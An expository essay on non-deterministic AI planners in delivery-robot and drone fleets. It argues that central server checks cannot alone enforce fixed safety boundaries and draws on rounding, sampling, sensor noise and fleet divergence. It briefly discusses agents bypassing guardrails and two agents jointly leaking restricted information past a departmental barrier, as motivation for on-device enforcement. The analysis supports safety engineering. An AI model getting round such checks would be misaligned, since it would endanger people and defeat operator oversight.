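# Non-deterministic AI in device fleets and the enforcement of fixed boundaries

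## Device fleets, central checks and fixed boundaries

A device fleet is a set of machines of one design that one organisation runs or supplies, each acting on its own surroundings. Robotaxis, sidewalk delivery robots, drones and hospital robots work in such fleets, and in many of them an onboard AI component now chooses what the machine does next. Operators and regulators want certain limits to hold whatever that component chooses. A server can store the rules and check each action before a device takes it, but arguably it cannot enforce the limits alone once the devices number in the thousands, vary in their choices and sometimes lose their connection.

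### How a device senses, plans and acts

A mobile robot repeats the same loop many times a second. Its sensors take measurements, perception software uses these to estimate where the robot is and what surrounds it, a planner proposes the next action, and a controller converts that action into commands for motors and brakes. The planner is the AI component, and nobody has proved it safe.

Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, the American delivery company's annual report for 2025, describes a working fleet. The robots carry lidar (which measures distance with a laser), ultrasonic sensors and cameras. Onboard AI models identify sidewalk surfaces, intersections, traffic signals, obstacles, pedestrians and vehicles, and predict the paths of anything moving. *Who we are*, from Starship, another delivery company, lists twelve cameras, radar and time-of-flight sensors for a robot that weighs about 38 kg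 and travels at roughly 6.4 km/h.

Most of this computing has to happen on the device. A robot that sent its camera images to a data centre and waited for instructions would lose time on every round trip. Local processing also reduces the need for a constant connection and keeps sensitive recordings near their source, according to INFORMS's *Edge AI and Regulatory Readiness* (2025), an article for practitioners. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes two drawbacks: more maintenance and limits on the type and complexity of model that the hardware can run.

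Other work stays in the cloud or with people. Delivery platforms send the orders, and engineers send out new software. At Serve Robotics, remote supervisors follow the fleet over mobile networks and video, and help when a robot is at an intersection or cannot find a way through. They do not steer each machine. The robots can drive unsupervised in certain environments, so one supervisor can oversee several deliveries at once.

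How much a device can rely on outside help depends on its connection. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) sorts AI devices into five connectivity regimes, C0 to C4. An edge-assisted device (C1) can reach the cloud but computes locally for speed or privacy. An offline-capable device (C2) runs entirely on its own and synchronises from time to time, so its information can become outdated. An air-gapped device (C4) has no external connection, and staff bring data to it by a controlled manual procedure. A delivery robot on a mobile network is edge-assisted most of the time but must operate like an offline-capable device wherever coverage ends.

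Some simpler machines already work this way. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) describes a charging station that stores more than 25,000 customer entries, along with payment tokens that stay valid offline for a set period, so it can keep admitting drivers during a long network outage.

### How a central check works

A central check is a decision by a server or by remote staff on whether a device may take an action. In the simplest form, the device sends a proposed action to the server and follows the server's decision. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards institute, names the parts of this process in ordinary computer networks. A policy decision point computes the decision from the applicable policies. A policy enforcement point carries out the decision when somebody requests access to a protected resource. A policy information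 point supplies the facts needed for the decision.

Suppose a robot is about to turn into a side street. The decision point is the server that holds the rules, and the information point is the feed of robot positions and street closures that the server reads. Even if the policy is wholly central, the enforcement point has to be on the robot, because only a component between the planner and the motors can keep the wheels still until the server's answer arrives.

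Networking has long used this design. In the network architectures SANE and Ethane, one logically central controller made access decisions and the switches enforced them. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for AI agents, on the grounds that a guardrail cannot reliably enforce anything if the agent can bypass it. It also adopts Ethane's condition that a policy is effective only if all traffic passes through the enforcement point.

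*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives a further reason to judge actions from outside the agent. It defines a policy as a function that takes the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the step it proposes and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the proposed step violates the policy. In one example, an advisory agent and a trading agent at the same financial institution each keep to their permissions, yet together they carry restricted information across a barrier between their departments. Only an evaluator that sees both agents can catch this. Remote staff could in principle do the evaluating, but Kaptein and colleagues expect a fleet of agents to generate more requests than people can meaningfully review. Their framework is conceptual, the paper reports no experiments, and the agents it considers are office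 software that reads databases and sends e-mail.

Moving machines are harder to govern than software. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a blocked message in a software system leaves nothing physical behind, whereas a robot exerts contact forces and has people close by, and a collision can't be undone. A server that refuses an e-mail need do nothing more, but a robot on a pavement keeps rolling while it waits for an answer, and it still has to act if the answer is no or never comes. Such machines therefore need a fallback, a simple behaviour such as braking or landing that takes over when a check fails.

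European drone law contains a nearly pure example of a central check. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) governs U-space, airspace in which drones may fly only with the support of certain digital services. Before each flight, the operator submits a request to a certified service provider. The provider checks that the request is complete, that the flight does not intersect in space and time with any other authorised flight, and that it respects current airspace restrictions. If the provider accepts the request, it states how far the drone may deviate from the plan. When the drone is ready, the operator asks the provider to activate the authorisation and may start the flight only after the provider confirms. During the flight, the provider keeps checking authorisations against new restrictions and manned traffic, and can change or withdraw those authorisations.

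This check applies to whole flights. The provider approves a flight plan with a tolerance around it and leaves the drone and its operator to handle individual gusts of wind. A member state may also require a conformance monitoring service, which alerts the operator when a drone exceeds its tolerance. A person or an automated system must then bring the drone back.

According to Serve Robotics, if a remote supervisor unintentionally puts one of its robots at risk of a collision, automatic emergency braking overrides the command and stops the robot. In that situation, final authority rests with an on-device check rather than the supervisor. An on-device check is a component on the device that tests a proposed action and can block or replace it.

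### Boundaries, operating domains and safety properties

A boundary is a limit on behaviour that must hold whatever the planner proposes. An instruction to prefer the quicker route is not a boundary, because the operator expects exceptions. A boundary is fixed in the sense that the planner cannot trade it off against other goals, such as avoiding a late delivery. It can still change, as when a city closes a street on Monday and reopens it on Friday.

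An operating domain is the set of places, times and conditions in which a device is approved to act. Engineers often use the term "operational design domain", or ODD, for the conditions in which an automated driving system is supposed to work properly. Serve Robotics gives roadway types, speed range and environmental conditions as examples. Starship maps pavement routes and crossing points before service begins in an area, and its robots cross roads only at those points. Evidence about a boundary usually applies to only one domain. For example, a stopping distance measured on dry paving is a poor predictor of stopping distance on ice.

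Computer science has more exact terms for requirements on a running system, which Leslie Lamport brought to the study of concurrent programs in 1977. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a robot leaving its service area. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the robot delivering its parcel. "Safety" in this sense need not involve injury, so a rule against playing music after ten in the evening is also a safety property.

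In the formal definitions, a run of the system is an infinite sequence of states (s₀, s₁, s₂, …), and a property P is the set of runs that comply.

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can comply. The bad thing has occurred at an identifiable point, and nothing later undoes it.
- P is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch has at least one continuation that complies. However long the customer has waited, the parcel may still come.

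Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Deliver within 40 minutes" is a safety property because it has been violated once 40 minutes pass without a delivery.

A component that monitors a run can, if it has the right information, intervene before a robot violates a safety property. It can't do the same for an open-ended requirement to deliver, because there is no specific moment at which that requirement is violated. A fleet can also satisfy many safety properties by doing nothing. For example, robots locked in their depot never hit anyone. An operator who wants deliveries as well as boundaries therefore has to consider how often the checks stop robots.

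### An invented fleet of delivery robots

Take an invented case: 2,000 delivery robots in one city, all copies of one design, each with a planner on board and a mobile connection to the operator's server. Fleets of that size exist. Kataria (2026), in *Serve Robotics’ revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million*, puts that company's fleet at roughly 2,050 robots at the end of the first quarter of 2026, though across 44 cities, so the invented city is far more crowded. Four rules bind its robots:

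- Rule 1: Always be able to stop before reaching a person.
- Rule 2: Stay inside the mapped service area.
- Rule 3: Do not enter a street closed for works.
- Rule 4: Never more than 20 robots in the station square.

All four rules are safety properties, and their exact wording determines what counts as a violation. A robot breaks Rule 1 whenever its stopping distance exceeds the gap to a person ahead, even if that person steps aside and is unharmed. Rule 3 forbids entering, so a robot already in the street when the works begin has not broken it and may drive out.

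The rules differ in what a robot must know to follow them. For Rule 1, its own sensors and brakes provide most of what it needs, and for Rule 2 it needs its position and a stored map. Rule 3 requires the current list of closed streets, which the city may have updated a minute ago. That list is shared state, meaning facts about the rest of the fleet or about current policy that a device cannot observe by itself. Rule 4 also requires shared state, and it is a joint rule, meaning that it limits what several devices do together and no single device can see when it is broken. For example, the twenty-first robot to enter the square can break the rule while driving exactly as the twentieth did.

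Some real regulations resemble these rules. The Los Angeles transport department's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021) set a limit of 5 miles per hour on sidewalks and crosswalks and required operators to declare their service areas when they applied for a permit. It also capped each operator at 75 devices based within one neighbourhood council area. That cap resembles Rule 4 but is much easier to police, because it concerns where the devices are based rather than how many are in the square at every instant. The closest match to Rule 3 is in the European Commission's drone regulation, under which service providers send out temporary airspace restrictions with the time of the update and a version number or a period of validity, so that an operator can tell whether the information is current.

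### The argument in numbered premises

The argument against relying on a central check has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Decisions vary. The same planner, in what looks like the same situation, may propose different actions. This is non-determinism.
2. Copies diverge. Devices that began as copies of one system come to differ in lasting ways.
3. Connections fail or are too slow. Some decisions fall due while the server is out of reach, or before its answer could arrive.
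4. Scale makes rare failures common. An error that one robot would make once in 38 years turns up about once a week among 2,000.
5. Therefore a central check alone cannot enforce fixed boundaries across the fleet.

Because of variation and divergence, testing one robot thoroughly would not justify trusting the other 1,999 without checking them. Kaptein and colleagues observe that software agents likewise have no single behaviour to verify. A server could still block forbidden actions if it received every proposed action in time and had the information to judge it. It would not need to know why the planner proposed an action or how one robot had come to differ from another.

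The argument therefore depends mainly on the connection. A robot in an underpass, or one with a child suddenly in front of it, has to act without the server's answer. An operator might accept such gaps in a fleet of five robots, because a gap will seldom coincide with a bad proposal. But in a fleet of 2,000, the operator has to expect that the two will sometimes coincide.

Defenders of central control can reasonably reply that a robot should stop when it receives no answer. This mostly works for Rules 2, 3 and 4, since a robot that waits at the corner enters neither the closed street nor the station square. It helps less with Rule 1, which requires the robot to stop in time. Defenders who make this reply also concede that the central check does not work alone, because a component on the robot has to detect that no permission has arrived and apply the brakes.

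The conclusion applies only to central checks. It does not rule out a runtime monitor on the robot that can brake without outside approval, or a server that allocates places in the station square before the robots set off. The server is still needed because a robot that senses only its own surroundings cannot count the other robots in the square.

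## What non-deterministic means for a device

The argument's first premise is that decisions vary. People use "non-determinism" for variation that has several unrelated causes. Engineers can remove some of these causes with modest code changes, but others come from the street and the sensors.

A calculation is deterministic if the same inputs always give the same output. A planner has more inputs than the scene in front of it. Write its action as

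a = f(x, m, r, h)

where x is the sensor data, m is what the device has stored (its map, its task, its recent history), r is any random numbers the planner draws, and h is the hardware and software that carry out the calculation. If all four match exactly in two runs, the action matches too. Two runs that look the same to a bystander can still end in different actions for these reasons:

- **Random sampling:** the planner draws different random numbers, so r differs.
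- **Numerical differences:** the device rounds differently, adds numbers in another order or uses another processor, so h differs.
- **Sensor differences:** two cameras, or one camera at two moments, record the same scene differently, so x differs.
- **Sensitivity:** f reacts so strongly to its input that a change in x too small for anyone to notice changes the action.

Sensitive behaviour is deterministic in the strict sense, but an observer who cannot measure x precisely enough has no way to predict it.

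### Random sampling

Many AI models score each option and then draw one at random, with higher-scored options more likely to be drawn. The scores z₁, z₂, … are usually converted to probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where a lower temperature T favours the top score more strongly. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four options scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, so the model picks a different option from its top-scored one more than a third of the time. At T = 0.5 the top option's probability rises to 87%. Developers can also make the model always take the top-scored option, which is called greedy decoding.

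Models that control robots often sample as well. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) tests three of them, each producing 32 actions at a time. The robot performs 15 actions per second, so one round of sampling determines about two seconds of movement.

Sampling can decide whether a robot succeeds. *TapSampling* (2026) reports that VPP, a robot-control model, completed an average of 4.39 tasks in a row on a benchmark that gives a simulated arm chains of tasks. With up to four retries after a failure, the average rose to about 4.72, which suggests that some failures were due to unlucky sampling. Random choice also occurs in machines without a neural network. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes an industrial lift dispatcher that uses a partly random search to assign lifts to calls, so the same calls can lead to different assignments.

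These random numbers normally come from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic program that starts from a number called a seed. The same seed gives the same sequence, so an engineer who records the seed can repeat the draw. *Retriever* (2026), a paper on robot software, therefore treats a random policy as a deterministic function with one extra input.

### Rounding and the order of addition

A planner that never draws a random number can still vary in its output, because computers round the numbers they calculate. Most AI models use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one. It therefore has only 128 values between 2 and 4, spaced 2/128 ≈ 0.0156 apart.

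Suppose a delivery robot at a kerb scores two actions. Waiting scores 2.016, which BF16 stores as 2.0156. The score for crossing is the sum of 2 and four small contributions of 0.007 each. The exact total is 2.028, so crossing should win by 0.012, a smaller gap than the spacing. Now let the processor round after every addition:

- If it starts from 2, the first addition gives 2.007. The nearest available values are 2 and 2.0156, so the result rounds back to 2. The other three contributions vanish in the same way, crossing scores 2, and the robot waits.
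- If it adds the small contributions first, it gets 0.028. Adding 2 gives 2.028, which rounds to 2.0313. Crossing now beats waiting, and the robot crosses.

The street, the model and the stored scores are the same in both cases, and only the order of addition differs. Many processors keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes the errors smaller. But a neural network performs a very large number of additions and feeds the results of each layer into the next.

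Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect in language models. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. The main tests used greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. They repeated each test on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU (the parallel processors that run most AI models), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The table shows how much one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, varied across the 12 set-ups on the AIME'24 mathematics contest. Answer length is in tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time.

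| Number format | Binary digits after the leading one | Spacing between 2 and 4 | Standard deviation of accuracy | Standard deviation of answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0156 | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.00195 | 5.74 points | 5,990 tokens |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000024 | 0 | 0 |

The contest has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems. On MATH500, a larger set, the same model's accuracy in BF16 varied by about 1 point. Yet over 90% of its answers there differed somewhere between set-ups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another set-up, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model chose "have" instead and continued the answer from that word.

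DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B writes long chains of reasoning, so a small difference has many chances to grow. The two models in the experiment that answer without such chains varied by less than 2 points on the contest. A planner that outputs a short command is probably more like those two models.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, explain why near-ties matter. They ran each test 50 times on a single processor in BF16 and compared the token probabilities. About 90% of them varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 changed noticeably. This follows from the softmax function, where a small change δ in one token's score shifts its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. The shift is 0.25δ at p = 0.5 but only 0.01δ at p = 0.99.

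For a robot, rounding matters mostly when two actions score almost equally. Often either action would be fine, as when the robot can pass a lamp post on the left or the right. A near-tie between braking and driving on is more worrying, but there the model's scores were already a poor guide before rounding.

### Batch composition

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads on the GPU. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, attributes it instead to changes in batch size. When a GPU multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times, the results agree to the last bit. But a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so someone who sends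 the same request twice can get slightly different scores, even though the server would give identical results if it received exactly the same set of requests both times.

To test this, Thinking Machines asked a large language model, Qwen3-235B, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company switched to batch-invariant code, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. In a separate speed test, a workload took 26 seconds without this code and 55 seconds with it, or 42 after some optimisation.

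The effect of batch size is less clear. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, but Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones.

### Cameras and image processing

Language models receive exact text, but a robot's planner depends on measurements. An early experiment shows how much those measurements can matter. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) mounted five different phones in front of a computer screen in a closed room with light-blocking curtains. The screen displayed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks from a set of 1,537 images, and the phones photographed them from five angles. The researchers ran the same image classifier, MobileNetV2, on all 68,125 photos.

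Accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59% and 64%. But for 14–17% of the images, the classifier was right on at least one phone's photo and wrong on at least one other's, which the accuracy figures alone would not have shown.

The researchers then varied one stage at a time. They converted the same raw photos with two image-editing programs, which stood in for the phones' image processors, and 14% of the results became unstable in this sense. Changing the file format made 9.7% unstable, and changing the level of JPEG compression made 7.6% unstable. The phones' computing hardware mattered far less. When five phones classified the same stored pictures, 0.64% of the results were unstable, and the researchers traced this to differences in how the phones decoded JPEG files. The disagreement disappeared with PNG files.

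Their main remedy, stability training, adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L₀ + αLₛ

Here L₀ penalises wrong labels, Lₛ penalises different outputs for two versions of the same picture, and α sets the balance between them. Training on matching photos from a Samsung phone and an iPhone reduced instability between the two phones to 3.9%, compared with 7.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Using only ten iPhone photos per class gave 4.2%, and using artificial distortions, which need no new photos, gave 4.5%. The paper's headline figure is a reduction of about 75%, but the best result is only 46% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

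The 14–17% figure does not predict how robots will perform, because MobileNetV2 is a small, old classifier and a delivery fleet may use a single camera model. Newer phone experiments support the finding that the processor matters little when the input is a stored file. *Mobile AI Factory* (2026) compared language models on a server GPU and on a OnePlus 15 phone. On the phone's CPU, its general-purpose processor, the scores for eight tasks differed from the server's by at most 0.0014. The largest gap, 0.016, was in spam detection, where a few messages near the decision boundary can change the score.

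But average scores can hide changes in individual answers, as *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) found when it varied number format, GPU type and batch size for a class of language models. *Heirloom* (2026), which studies personalised models on phones, compared individual results from a phone and a GPU and found that the top label differed on 26 of 2,260 inputs, or about 1.2%. In *Phase Matters* (2026), a phone captioned the same image on its CPU and on its NPU, a chip built for AI. Both captions mentioned the autumn park, the cat and the bench, but one described the cat's eyes and posture and the other its fur. These experiments used identical stored inputs, so they leave out the differences between cameras that dominated in 2020.

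### Sensitivity to small changes

Cidon and colleagues also took two photos of a water bottle about a second apart, with a Samsung phone that nobody touched in between. The classifier labelled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle". The photos look identical and differ only slightly in their pixels. A deterministic classifier would label the first photo "bubble" every time, but no phone will take exactly that photo again.

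A chain of decisions can enlarge such a difference. Suppose an error of 1 mm in a robot's position doubles with each decision, because each decision starts from wherever the previous one left the robot. After ten decisions the error is about 1 m. An observer would have to measure the starting point to a thousandth of a millimetre to predict the position to within 1 m after twenty decisions. Most controllers correct errors instead of doubling them, so this kind of growth is most likely where the robot has to choose, for instance between going left and going right around an obstacle.

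Researchers can separate sensitivity from sampling by fixing the random seed. *Same Goal, Different Words* runs pairs of differently worded instructions for the same goal, using the same seed within each pair, so different seeds can't explain a difference in movement. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) examines a related sensitivity in models that predict the results of a robot's actions. It also logs which processor each run used, because one of its measures varies by 2–4% between CPU and GPU.

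### What remains on a device that serves one request at a time

A planner that runs on a robot doesn't share its processor with other customers' requests, so it avoids the changing server load that Thinking Machines blames for most variation. A similar effect could return if the software processes all the objects a camera detects as one batch, because the batch size would change with the number of objects in view.

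Rounding still occurs, but it repeats exactly as long as the same program runs on the same processor in the same way. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), repeated runs of a robot-control model with greedy decoding were identical. In *Heirloom*, nine reruns across four training configurations on one phone reproduced the results to the last bit. Two phones with different NPUs also produced identical results. The rounding can change when an update alters the program or the software moves work from one processor to another.

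Timing causes more trouble. A robot usually runs several programs at once, which exchange messages. If the perception program finishes a few milliseconds late, the planner may work from the previous image. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) ran a vehicle simulation 30 times with identical settings, and the results differed even without simulated sensor noise. The paper attributes the differences to computing times that varied between asynchronous programs and to a non-deterministic solver in the motion controller. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* names similar causes for a small wheeled robot, including image capture, scheduling and message delays.

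Heat can also affect timing. In *Phase Matters*, 15 minutes of continuous work heated a phone's CPU to 82 °C and made it slow down, while the NPU levelled off at 66 °C and did not slow down. A planner could therefore take longer on a hot processor than on a cool one, and so act on an older image.

Random sampling, sensor noise and sensitivity do not depend on other users, so they all remain.

### Restoring determinism

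Engineers can remove this variation from the planner's calculation by fixing the seed and using batch-invariant code. Hydari and Iqbal explain that two copies with the same model, context and generator state compute the same probabilities, draw the same number and pick the same option. They then begin the next step in matching states, and so on to the end. The extra memory and running time can be acceptable. Full FP32 doubles both compared with BF16, according to Yuan and colleagues. Their own method, which stores the model in BF16 but calculates in FP32, uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverge.

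This guarantee depends on the equipment. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying the output of AI models, notes that batch-invariant code gives identical results only if the model, software and device stay the same. It expects statistical comparison to remain necessary on mixed hardware. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) similarly treats bit-for-bit agreement as a useful diagnostic, but bases its claims on whether repeated trials are statistically compatible. A fleet with two generations of processor would face the same problem, even without the lasting differences that updates and repairs introduce.

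Setting a seed cannot make conditions on a real street repeat, and even simulated streets are hard to repeat. In the driving simulator CARLA, pedestrians move at random even with the same seed, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025). *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which one-third of CARLA driving scenarios were potentially flaky, meaning that the same test may pass on one run and fail on the next. So a robot's decisions in a city vary even if its planner is deterministic.

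Determinism is still useful for replay. After a robot enters a closed street, engineers can feed the recorded sensor data, seed and message timing into the same software and get the same decision. They can then change one input at a time to find the cause. This requires complete records. If a robot consults a remote model whose answers vary, *Retriever* recommends logging the answers. The records also need to include the exact software version. *Same Goal, Different Words* did not record the exact revision of one of its three models, and acknowledges that this limits reproduction. Delta debugging shrinks a failing test to the smallest version that still fails. It is harder when the failure is intermittent, because an engineer who removes an obstacle from the test and sees the robot succeed cannot tell whether the obstacle contributed to the failure.

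Determinism is of limited help in testing. If a random planner enters a closed street on 1% of approaches, fifty test runs have a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of showing no violation. A deterministic planner needs only one run to show whether it enters the street on a given recorded input, but a camera on a real street will almost never produce exactly that input again.

### Repeatability and compliance

A planner is repeatable if the same inputs always lead to the same action. A robot complies with a boundary if every action it takes stays within the limit. Neither property implies the other.

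Suppose a planner mistakes a certain kind of roadworks barrier for a parked bicycle. If the planner is deterministic, it proposes entering the closed street every time it receives the same image, and all 2,000 robots in the hypothetical fleet have the same fault. With random sampling, some of them might stop. Fixing the seed would make the fault easier to investigate but would not keep the robots out of the street.

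A robot with a random planner can still always comply with a fixed boundary. Let S(x) be the set of actions that the boundary permits in situation x. An on-device check sends the planner's proposed action a to the motors if a is in S(x), and otherwise substitutes a fallback b that is also in S(x). The action that reaches the motors is therefore in S(x) however the planner chose a, including when its choice varies because of sampling, rounding or sensitivity. This holds only if the check examines every action and a permitted fallback always exists.

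Hydari and Iqbal similarly recommend that software agents' actions be validated before execution and that seeded runs be used for diagnosis, but they warn that such runs do not show that the agent will behave deterministically in production. An operator may want to keep some randomness. Two identical deterministic robots that meet in a narrow passage can keep stepping to the same side and blocking each other, while a random choice would soon let them pass.

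Sensor differences are harder to handle, because the check also relies on measurements. Noise that distorts the planner's estimate of the distance to a pedestrian can distort the check's estimate in the same way. If the distance sensor may be wrong by 10 cm, the check has to leave an extra 10 cm of clearance, however repeatable the planner is.

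## How copies of one system come to differ, and how change is approved

The argument's second premise is that copies diverge. Two robots that leave the factory with the same parts and software develop lasting differences, such as a worn brake or an outdated model in one of them. Sampling and camera noise, by contrast, cause only momentary variation. In the formula a = f(x, m, r, h), divergence is a lasting difference in the stored information m, the hardware and software h, or the function f itself.

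Differences between copies matter most to people who rely on tests, because a test of one robot is evidence about another only to the extent that the two are the same system.

### Staggered updates and mixed hardware

An operator usually sends a new software version to a few robots first and extends the release to the others once those few have run well for some days. This limits the damage from a faulty version, but it also leaves the fleet running several versions most of the time. Some robots also fall behind because they are in repair or have no connection when the update goes out.

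Suppose the operator of the invented fleet of 2,000 delivery robots releases a version every 14 days, and installation delays are spread evenly from 0 to 28 days. If each robot always has the same delay, then seven days after a release 500 robots run the newest version, 1,000 run the previous one and 500 run the one before that. Faster installation would reduce this mix of versions, but it would also shorten the trial that protects the fleet. Maps and lists of closed streets have their own versions, so a street can be marked closed on one robot and open on another with an identical planner.

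Robots in a fleet come to differ in hardware because operators buy them in batches. When a supplier stops making a camera, later robots carry its successor, and repair shops mix old and new parts. The phone experiment by Cidon and colleagues suggests that a new camera can change a robot's decisions even if its software stays the same.

Wear has a similar effect. A robot travelling at 6.4 km/h (1.78 m/s) that brakes at 3 m/s² needs v²/2a ≈ 0.53 m to stop once its brakes act. If worn tyres reduce its deceleration to 2 m/s², it needs 0.79 m. A robot that still assumes the shorter distance can break Rule 1, which requires it to be able to stop before reaching a person.

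### Compressed models and the number of systems

A planner that runs well on the newest robots may be too large or too slow for the oldest, so engineers prepare a compressed version. A common method, quantisation, stores each of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with fewer bits. A weight between −1 and 1 can take 256 values about 0.008 apart with 8 bits, but only 16 values about 0.133 apart with 4 bits. A weight of 0.300 becomes about 0.302 in the 8-bit version and 0.333 in the 4-bit version. Engineers can also delete weights that seem to matter little, or train a small model to imitate a large one.

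Rounding during a calculation affects one result at a time, but compression changes the model's weights, so the robot runs a different planner from then on. The original and compressed planners may have nearly the same average accuracy and still produce different plans for particular scenes.

These differences multiply. A fleet with 3 hardware types, 4 software versions and 2 compression levels can contain

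3 × 4 × 2 = 24

different systems before any robot has learned anything. In the invented fleet, that is an average of 83 robots per system. If a full series of tests takes a week per system, testing all 24 one after another takes 24 weeks, and in that time the operator releases twelve more versions.

The true number may be lower than 24, because the fleet may not use every combination. If each hardware type always runs the same compression level, there are only 12 systems. An operator can cut the number further by withdrawing old hardware or by keeping robots in the depot until they have the current version. Both measures cost money, but they give the operator control over this part of the divergence.

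### Memory and context

A robot can also start to behave differently while its weights stay fixed. It may store which kerb ramps were blocked, where it got stuck, or how long a crossing usually takes. If the planner includes a language model, the robot may keep notes that the model reads before its next decision. These records and notes are part of m in the formula.

The number of possible memories grows much faster than the number of software versions. Twenty stored facts, each either true or false, allow 2²⁰, or about a million, different memories. Most of the 2,000 robots could therefore have a memory that no other robot shares.

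Differences in stored memories are usually harmless. One robot may keep to the left side of a square because it once met a crowd on the right. But a wrong memory can persist. Suppose a robot crosses a works site while the barrier is down and stores the street as passable. If its planner gives that memory more weight than the current list of closures, the robot may enter the street again, while a robot without the memory stays out. Erasing the first robot's stored memories makes the two alike again, but also deletes any that were useful.

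### Training on the device and federated learning

On-device training changes the weights. In the simplest method, each training step is

w ← w − η∇L(w)

where w stands for the weights, L measures the planner's error on the robot's recent data, ∇L points in the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The robot repeatedly moves its weights a little way in the direction that reduces its own error. Two robots with different routes have different data, so their weights move apart.

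Copies of one system can come to differ dangerously even if they learn only a single number. Suppose each robot starts out braking when its person detector gives a score above 0.50, and raises this threshold by 0.01 after every false alarm. A robot in a park brakes for windblown leaves twenty times, which raises its threshold to 0.70, while a robot in a shopping street has no false alarms and stays at 0.50. If each detector then gives a person a score of 0.60, the shopping-street robot brakes and the park robot drives on, even though both followed the same learning rule correctly.

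The repeated runs in *Heirloom* showed that the arithmetic of training need not add any variation. If a robot keeps its starting weights, its training data and the exact program, an engineer can therefore reconstruct how it came to differ from the other copies.

Federated learning lets devices learn from each other without sending their raw data to a server. The server sends out a shared model, each device trains its copy on local data, and the devices return their new weights. The server then combines them, usually as a weighted average:

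w = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₖ

Here wₖ are the weights from device k, nₖ is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total number of examples. If three robots train on 100, 100 and 200 examples and return values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 for one weight, the shared value is 0.6. The robots are copies again once they have all installed the shared weights, so federated learning by itself makes them differ only between rounds of averaging.

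Lasting divergence comes from local personalisation, in which each device keeps some weights of its own. Robot k runs a combination (w, vₖ) of shared weights w and private weights vₖ. When the server replaces w, vₖ stays the same, even though the robot learned it alongside the old w. In the hypothetical fleet, one central update therefore creates 2,000 new, untested combinations.

### Fleets that run frozen models

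Many developers avoid the problem by not letting devices learn after deployment. Intertek (2025), a testing company, writes that the vast majority of deployed AI systems run with parameters fixed before deployment and that only a small subset keep updating them in operation, though it gives no count of products. People often describe robotaxis this way: the cars record what happens, and the company trains a new model centrally and sends it to them as an update.

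If that description is right, the objection to the second premise is strong. Copies would not differ through training or personalisation on the device, and their differences would mostly come down to a list of known combinations. Engineers can test each combination before release, and the operator can refuse to run any that is not on the list. A fleet that receives a new model every two weeks changes about 26 times a year, but each model exists in the laboratory before it is deployed.

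Some products change in use, such as a phone keyboard that learns its owner's vocabulary, but a keyboard's mistakes do little harm. Learned safety functions seem rare in heavy machines. The European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the minutes of a meeting held that April, records a representative of the European standards bodies saying that AI-based safety systems did not appear to be in use in many machines.

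Even when weights are frozen, memories accumulate and brakes wear. The premise that copies diverge therefore holds for a frozen fleet, though in a weaker form, because an operator who keeps good records knows most of the differences. There is much less support for the claim that on-device learning is a present danger in robot fleets, which rests more on what developers may do next than on documented products.

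### Approving changes in advance: the FDA's plans

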